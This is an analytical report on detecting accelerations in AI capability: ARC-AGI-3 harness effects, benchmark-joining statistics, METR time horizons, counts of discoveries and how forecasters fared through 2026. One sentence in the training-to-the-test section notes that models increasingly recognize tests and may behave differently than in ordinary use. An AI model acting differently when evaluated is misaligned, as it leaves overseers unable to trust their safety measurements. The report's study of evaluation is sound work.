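If Tufa Labs' final entry resembled its June one, its 72.56% is partly evidence that small open models have improved, but it does not make the entry as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the best general models' scores come from a narrow range of tasks. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but stressed that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The day after Astra reached 100%, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were complaining of failures.

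### Training aimed at the test

A company can also prepare the model itself by training it on imitations of the public games, much as it could with ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles. The hidden games offer little protection against this because they share the public games' grid, colors and controls.

A new format is a better check. The models from DeepSeek and Thinking Machines that scored around 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 6% on ARC-AGI-3, as one would expect if their training had been aimed at grid puzzles. The harness experiments weaken this inference. Unlike a grid puzzle, a game requires a model to remember its reasoning from one move to the next, so these models might also do much better with a different harness.

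According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into models eventually, as step-by-step reasoning was. This may have happened in 2026. In July, Schema made models write out the rules of each game as a program. In September, Astra wrote down rules and planned with them on its own. If OpenAI trained Astra to do this on similar games, the skill could be narrow. Even so, a method that works in a harness is a clue to what the next model will do without the harness.

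Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, so their behavior during a test may not match their behavior in ordinary use.

### How much of a jump or plateau comes from the setup

After Astra's launch, many news reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web, which published her article, did so too. The difference between those scores is 92 points. It falls to 55 points when both models use the standard harness, so the change of harness accounts for the other 37, or two fifths of the total.

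The split is different if the change in harness is counted first. If OpenAI's settings raised the log-odds of Sol's score as much on the semi-private games as on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 25% there. The harness would then account for about 18 points, or a fifth of the total, and the better model for the other 74. On either calculation, the jump would have been smaller without the change in setup, but it would still have happened. Testers could measure the harness's effect directly by running the old model on the new harness, and each of Astra's adapter runs in the table cost less than $20,000.

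The setup can account for much more of a plateau. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness and 95.35% with Schema, so a model can score low even when it already has most of the ability. An alarm set at 50% would have gone off on July 15 for someone watching outside programmers' results on the public games, and on September 3 for someone watching the standard harness. The first alarm would have come 50 days sooner but rested on weaker evidence.

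A laboratory can make the same mistake when it tests a model before release. OpenAI knew which settings its own products used, but within weeks of Sol's release, outsiders found a harness that more than doubled the score those settings gave on the public games. If the task had been breaking into computer networks, the company could have tested a model with its usual settings and judged it safe, even though a better harness would make it dangerous.

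## Statistical methods for detecting an acceleration

The best models usually pass through a benchmark's informative range in a year or two, and on ARC-AGI-3 with the best harness they did so in under two months. That record is too short to show whether AI is improving faster than before, and scores on the next test start near zero again, on a different scale. Researchers have tried to get around this by joining many tests into one long series and looking for a trend break, a date at which the slope changes.

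### Joining the tests

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used their logistic equation, which relates a model's score to its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The method works because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose model A scores 60% on a reading test, and model B scores 80% on the same test and 10% on a mathematics test that A never took. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is about 1 unit more capable than A, and the mathematics test is about 3.6 units harder than the reading test, so A would score about 4% on the mathematics test.

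A computer chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing all 1,324 scores. The scores determine only the relative distances between models and tests, so the researchers also had to choose a zero point and a unit. They did this by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

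More than four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks are missing. Even so, the overall pace doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues left out random benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, 95% of the refits gave a pace between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55. They also checked whether companies had inflated the scale by training for the benchmarks they advertise. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that companies report than on others, a gap equal to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time.

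Epoch AI, where three of the paper's five authors worked, publishes a running version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it says combines 41 benchmarks. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration by simulating data in which they knew when it happened. In one example, 600 simulated models were released between 2020 and 2030, and capability began to grow twice as fast at the start of 2027. The 30 benchmarks, also simulated, got harder at a steady rate. Each model took a random quarter of them, and the researchers kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They estimated the models' capabilities from these scores and fitted a line with one bend to the best models, letting the computer choose the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected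 if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend.

With moderate noise (random variation between models) and every model speeding up, the researchers detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, with detection taking 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection came 27% sooner when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. To their surprise, the size of the acceleration hardly mattered, and they detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

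Noise strongly affects how soon an acceleration can be detected. At 0.55 units a year, capability grows by about 0.046 units a month, so if the pace doubles, models released three months later are about 0.14 units above the old trend. With the paper's example value of 0.05 units for the noise, that excess is almost three times the noise, and a few such models are enough to make the fitted trend line steeper. If the noise is four times as large, the excess after three months is smaller than the noise.

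Real data are harder to analyze because companies choose which scores to publish, whereas the imaginary models took tests at random. A better harness can also raise many models' scores at about the same time, which would look like an acceleration.

### How much to believe an alarm

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record.

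The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose that 10% of the periods checked contain an acceleration, and that the method detects 90% of those. (The 90% is an assumption, because the paper reports how long detection takes but not how often it fails.) Out of 1,000 periods, 100 contain an acceleration, and the method detects 90 of them. The other 900 periods produce 342 false alarms, at a rate of 38%. So 90 of the 432 alarms, or about 21%, are real.

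| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of an acceleration if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 90 | 126 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 90 | 342 | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 90 | 486 | 16% | 2.4% |

Even at the lowest false-positive rate, an alarm is more likely to be false than real. The absence of an alarm seems more informative because it lowers the chance of an acceleration from 10% to about 2%, but that figure depends on the assumed detection rate. If the method detected only half of all accelerations, the chance of one after no alarm would still be about 8%.

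The probability of an acceleration after an alarm also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who had other reasons to think an acceleration as likely as not would be about 70% sure after the same alarm. If two measures with these error rates both went off, and their errors were independent, the chance would rise from 10% to about 38%. Two indexes that draw on the same models and overlapping tests would raise it less.

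Rerunning the method after every major release also makes a false alarm more likely. Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends, so they require stronger evidence at the early checks. Ho and colleagues suggest that such sequential methods could make their method more reliable. For now, they recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

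### The break of 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on the real scores, it placed a break in April 2024. The best models had been improving by 0.352 units a year before then and improved by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The researchers had set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at a doubling, so this break did not meet it. A threshold of 1.5 would have detected the break but would also produce more false alarms.

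The estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The method may have dated the change too early, because it fits a bent line, which can't jump and has to start climbing beforehand to match a sudden step. But some of the speed-up seems to have come before reasoning models. In the paper's list of notable models, capability rises from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to only 1.67 for Claude 3 Opus a year later, then reaches 1.97 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these models had a reasoning stage.

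Researchers took a long time to establish that the pace had changed. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had noted a possible acceleration by March 2025, 11 months after the estimated break. Ho and colleagues published their estimate 20 months after the break. Nobody was running their method in mid-2024, so the delay doesn't show that the method is slow. However, it detected accelerations within two to three months only in simulations, and it hasn't been tested on an acceleration in progress.

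### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for an acceleration by comparing forecasts for four measures: the ECI, Kwa and colleagues' time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for models with and without a reasoning stage, and five curves that could steepen over time. Some of these five could steepen only gently, but one, a hyperbola, could steepen so sharply that it would reach infinity on a definite date.

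A flexible curve can match past data closely by fitting noise, so the researchers tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error over the following six months. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process through the rest of the record. They also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve predicted best, and whether more frequent releases could be mistaken for faster progress.

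The evidence for an acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. The pair of lines gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that companies have not concentrated their recent training on working under the test's limits, which give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The second is that only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration was narrower than the other three measures suggest. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2 also involves code, but its deliberately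 unusual problems make it the closest of the four to a novelty benchmark.

The pair of lines also depended on hindsight, because an analyst could use it only after reasoning models had appeared and been recognized as a separate group. It could not have forecast their arrival. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast progress was going. The choice of curve matters for preparation because a straight line and a hyperbola that look alike over two years can give very different dates for the next large advance.

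A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units that each represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of heating. Without such units, one can't say that AI is accelerating. A time horizon that doubles every four months is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a steepening curve on an axis in hours, so whether it counts as steady progress depends on the choice of axis.

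The objection is strong against claims that capability is growing exponentially, but weaker against claims of a trend break. Stretching an axis smoothly can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp bend on a particular date. With only a few dozen noisy data points, however, it is hard to tell a sharp bend from a gentle curve. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single bend its method is designed to detect.

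### Measuring tasks by their length

The time horizon avoids arbitrary units by measuring AI capability in terms of how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

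Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. That would be a 1.75-fold acceleration, close to the 1.95-fold that Ho and colleagues found from a much wider set of tests. The horizon and capability scales generally agree quite well. Ho and colleagues could predict a model's horizon, in minutes, from its capability *C* with the formula exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), which gives GPT-5 about three hours.

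METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the test "nearly saturated" (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The measurement therefore could not distinguish between two models that far apart. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

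METR also takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not evaluate every model. It had skipped several, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the time horizon could not show whether those two had made progress that their near-zero ARC-AGI-3 scores did not reflect.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is only about 10% faster than doubling every four months, so it gives little sign of a second acceleration like the one in 2024. However, an average over a long period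 could hide a change in its last few months.

The new tasks also revealed a weakness that a single time horizon would not show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't easily check either kind of work, so there is less opportunity to train models on it.

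METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon measurement. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from a few people's attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to more than four months of progress. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope, so it shouldn't interfere with detecting a trend break. But if METR recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, the error would vary with task length and could distort the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

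Time horizons are also shorter on companies' internal work than benchmark scores imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with horizons that companies measured on their own internal work, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even if a smooth upward trend on benchmarks predicts the next benchmark result well, it may therefore be a poor guide to how much work a model can take over.

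### Counting discoveries

Another approach skips tests and looks for an acceleration in what people and AI together have found. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects public records of discoveries and looks for a change in slope around January 2026. The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break in. The last column converts the 2026 count to a yearly rate and compares it with 2025.

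| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

An eightfold rise is obvious without a fitted curve, but its cause is less clear. In the records, AI is credited with most of the extra discoveries in cURL and OpenSSL, but with only 11% of Firefox's in 2026 and about 1% of Microsoft's. People may also have found more flaws because they spent much more money looking for them. In the first half of 2026, the number of published vulnerabilities was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to be using was only 10% higher. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so defenders may still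 have had time to respond when the count of discoveries rose.

In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but that count doesn't measure the papers' value. Lists of famous problems avoid that difficulty but are too short to show a trend. In METR's August tally, only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, by Grigori Perelman. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. According to Anthropic, as quoted by METR, an employee who was not a mathematician had prompted Claude to attempt it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Like an extremely hard benchmark, a list of seven such problems has a flat record before a jump.

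METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining around 50 rating points a year, and AI had contributed only five of the improvements in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR found this puzzling because many companies had announced that AI was making their own software more efficient. One possible explanation is that companies keep such discoveries secret. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November, does show a break in early 2026.

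These records show effects that no benchmark measures, but they lag because the effects appear only after the ability that causes them. A rise in published discoveries can give warning of later attacks or economic changes, but not of the ability that produced the rise.

### What one number leaves out

A combined index is useful because it always includes some tests on which models score in the middle of the range. When leading models all score near zero on one test, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026, an index can still rank them by their results on other tests. A fault in one test or harness also has less effect on the total.

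Progress over the rest of 2026 also looks less abrupt on the index than on ARC-AGI-3. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That is 24 points above GPT-5 in August 2025, a rise of about 19 points a year over 15 months. The pace that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024 is roughly 16 to 20 points a year on this scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet marks 130. If the pace doubled during those 15 months, it must have done so near the end. Over the last eight of those months, the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.4% to 81%.

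Fable 5.2 was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is only one data point. A single large advance can raise the level of the index without changing its slope, so a search for trend breaks may miss it or take months to detect it. Checking whether a new model falls outside the range predicted by the old trend is quicker. This check requires trustworthy error bars, which Epoch AI tried to improve in November with the method in Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new version gives a probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

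The ECI depends on published scores, which outsiders mostly get after a model's release, and Ho and colleagues excluded any model with three scores or fewer. Suppose a company's models begin to improve twice as fast on January 1, and the company releases each one three months after finishing it. The faster models start to reach the public in April, and if detection takes another two to three months, it comes in June or July, about half a year after the change. METR had privileged access to Anthropic and could look earlier in this process. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

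An index also misses any skill that its tests don't cover, and it dilutes a jump in a skill that only one of them covers. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined, only Cybench tests hacking. Suppose a model has scores on eight benchmarks, including Cybench, and its hacking ability alone rises by two units, more than three years of progress at the usual pace. Its overall capability score would rise by roughly a quarter of a unit, so it would look like an all-round model about five months ahead of schedule. If nobody had run Cybench on it, the jump would not affect the index.

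Analysts could catch some of these narrow jumps by checking how far each benchmark score is from what the index predicts. In this example, the Cybench score would be far higher than expected for a model of that overall capability, even though the index looked normal. The check would need no new data, but analysts would have to watch dozens of series instead of one, each with its own false alarms.

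## How forecasters fared

Forecasters have been predicting AI benchmark scores in organized contests since at least 2021. Most underestimated progress, and they made some of their worst errors when scores were still low. They did better once a new method was public.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would have on each of four tests as of June 30 in every year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. The tests included MMLU and a set of mathematics competition problems called MATH, on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

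The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, close to the 52% they had forecast for 2025. In log-odds, they expected the score to rise by about 0.7, and it rose by 2.6. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. Both scores fell outside their 90% confidence intervals.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to chance. Google announced the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the last day that counted. If it had announced the result a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, and the group gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%.

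*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the second round went better. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

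Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, also took part in a 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues. They initially gave a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on the MATH benchmark in 2024. A model passed that level by mid-2023. AI experts did better, but Steinhardt notes that this may be only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

Confidentiality kept the laboratory's early knowledge of GPT-4's MMLU result out of the public forecast. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, someone who had entered both contests wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known the result many months before the public. Another commenter replied that insiders should be encouraged to bet, since the aim is accuracy, and a third objected that doing so would break a promise of secrecy.

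### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey taken around the start of 2025. The survey covered five benchmarks, none of them a novelty benchmark. The table combines three of the survey's median forecasts with the first-year results of Steinhardt's contest. A positive error means AI did better than forecast.

| Test | Forecast made | Forecast for | Forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
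|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | August 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.9 |
| MMLU | August 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | August 2021 | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the system) | August 2021 | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.2 |
| FrontierMath | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
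| OSWorld (using a computer) | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but respondents made it just after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, so they had to predict only the progress that followed this jump. Their largest error was on Cybench, the test most closely related to an ability that could do harm.

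The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asks experts, superforecasters and the public questions about AI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened.

| Question, for the end of 2026 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
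| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

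The FrontierMath error is odd, because respondents to the earlier survey had expected 40% a year sooner. The later group did not have to be so pessimistic given the available evidence. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he was unsure this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made better forecasts afterwards.

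For the ARC tests, the evidence is a few predictions by individuals. Chollet correctly expected o3 to do poorly on ARC-AGI-2, and Ryan Greenblatt foresaw the effect of more computation on ARC-AGI-1. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Mike Knoop predicted what progress on the games would mean, not when it would come. These predictions can't show how well a panel would have foreseen the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.4% to 62.7%.

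### Right about the score, wrong about what followed

The 2025 survey's respondents got FrontierMath right, but few people foresaw what AI would do in research mathematics a year later. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Todd counts OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations as such a solution, about 28 years early. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy."

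Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He underestimated FrontierMath scores, and he also expected too large a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. A perfect forecast of the scores would not have corrected the second error, which was in how he interpreted them.

Ajeya Cotra of METR made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that about five months before the deadline she decided she had been wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her time horizon forecast already looked clearly too low by early March.

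Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. But many of them also expected AI to improve slowly, and weak AI would have had as little economic effect as capable AI that employers were slow to adopt. Their correct forecast is therefore poor evidence that they understood how quickly new abilities affect the economy.

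### Predictions of faster progress

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. However, the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. According to Todd, it predicted a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

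In early 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, in which AI might, for example, reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded the kind of training he had expected to produce them.

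Leaders of AI companies also tended to predict advances too early. Todd estimates that advances they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Most outsiders made a larger error by expecting advances too late.

Most of the errors, though not all, therefore came from expecting too little progress. Todd's comparison covers 18 months in which AI improved faster than its older trend, and everyone who relied on that trend made the same mistake, so dozens of low forecasts may reflect a single surprise. If progress slows in 2027, forecasters who have learned to expect acceleration could all expect too much.

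### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its dates three times in 2026, so we can see which evidence changed its forecasters' minds. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers. The reasons for the change included METR's time horizons and new coding models.

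The forecast dates hardly moved on August 16, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two inputs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: AI companies' revenue and how much AI was speeding up their programmers. They favored the second input, and extrapolated the growth of the speed-up until it reached the level they expected of an automated coder.

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors also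 gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index that combines many tests. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. In August, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4%.

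Lifland and colleagues then tried several extrapolations, using the pace of AI progress, employees' reports of how much AI sped up their work, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. None of these methods used a novelty benchmark as a separate input.

ARC-AGI-3 scores could have prompted the group to revise its forecasts earlier. The best score passed 5% on July 9, 124 days before the November revision, and reached 30.2% about three weeks before the August update, which changed little. But the group would have had difficulty reaching its eventual conclusion from those scores, because a model that plays unfamiliar games well does not necessarily speed up AI research. And if METR is right that the acceleration began in October 2025, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came about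 nine months late. On ARC-AGI-2, which was then in its informative range, the rate of improvement, measured in log-odds, rose by only about an eighth after November 2025.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's article *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). It is unclear which measurements persuaded Sentinel. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 Redwood Research post, raised its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because of AI performance on large programming tasks that are easy to check.

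In response to METR's report, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

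His complaint reflects the general rule that today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make later. Suppose a forecaster thinks next month's evidence has an 80% chance of moving their expected date to 2028 and a 20% chance of moving it to 2033. They should say 2029 now, because that is the average. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly, although a few large surprises could produce the same pattern. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models had all moved toward earlier dates for human-level AI. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

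The agreement among forecasters in November is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently, since many were reacting to the same report. If METR's estimate proves too high, their forecasts will all be wrong.

### Forecasting a jump of a new kind

Forecasters can at least use past errors to judge how wide a forecast's range should be. If a forecaster expects a score of 10% and the error is as large as the one on MATH in 2022, the actual score will be about 44%. A safety team could plan for that score even if it considers it unlikely.

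People can only score forecasts on questions that someone thought to ask. A contest held in 2024 could not have included ARC-AGI-3, which did not exist yet, and no contest can include a question about an ability that nobody has imagined. The more successful forecasts also came after a new method had appeared. Minerva was public before the second round of Steinhardt's contest, and respondents to the 2025 survey knew o3's FrontierMath score. Success at extrapolating from one jump is weak evidence that people would foresee the next one.

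Judging forecasters only by the jumps they missed would be just as misleading, because those jumps are memorable for being surprising. A fair count would also include jumps that people expected but that never came, such as the one Greenblatt thought plausible for 2025. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated its methods are.

The shortage matters most for unlikely events. Suppose a group gives a 4% chance to each of ten different jumps. If its probabilities are right and the events are independent, there is a 66% chance that none of the ten will happen. If the true probability of each is 10%, there is still a 35% chance that none will. So ten forecasts could easily fail to reveal that the group was underestimating the probability by more than half. Reliably distinguishing a 4% chance from a 10% chance would take a hundred or more such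 forecasts, far more than the number of comparable jumps since 2021.

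## Measurements taken inside the laboratories

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data that only Anthropic had. It changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence did. Seventeen days after the assessment came out, OpenAI published a measurement that its staff had long relied on privately. Developers can take such measurements while a model is in training, so a capability jump might appear in their data before it appears in any benchmark score.

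### How pretraining loss works

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9, 0.7 when *p* = 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* = 0.01.

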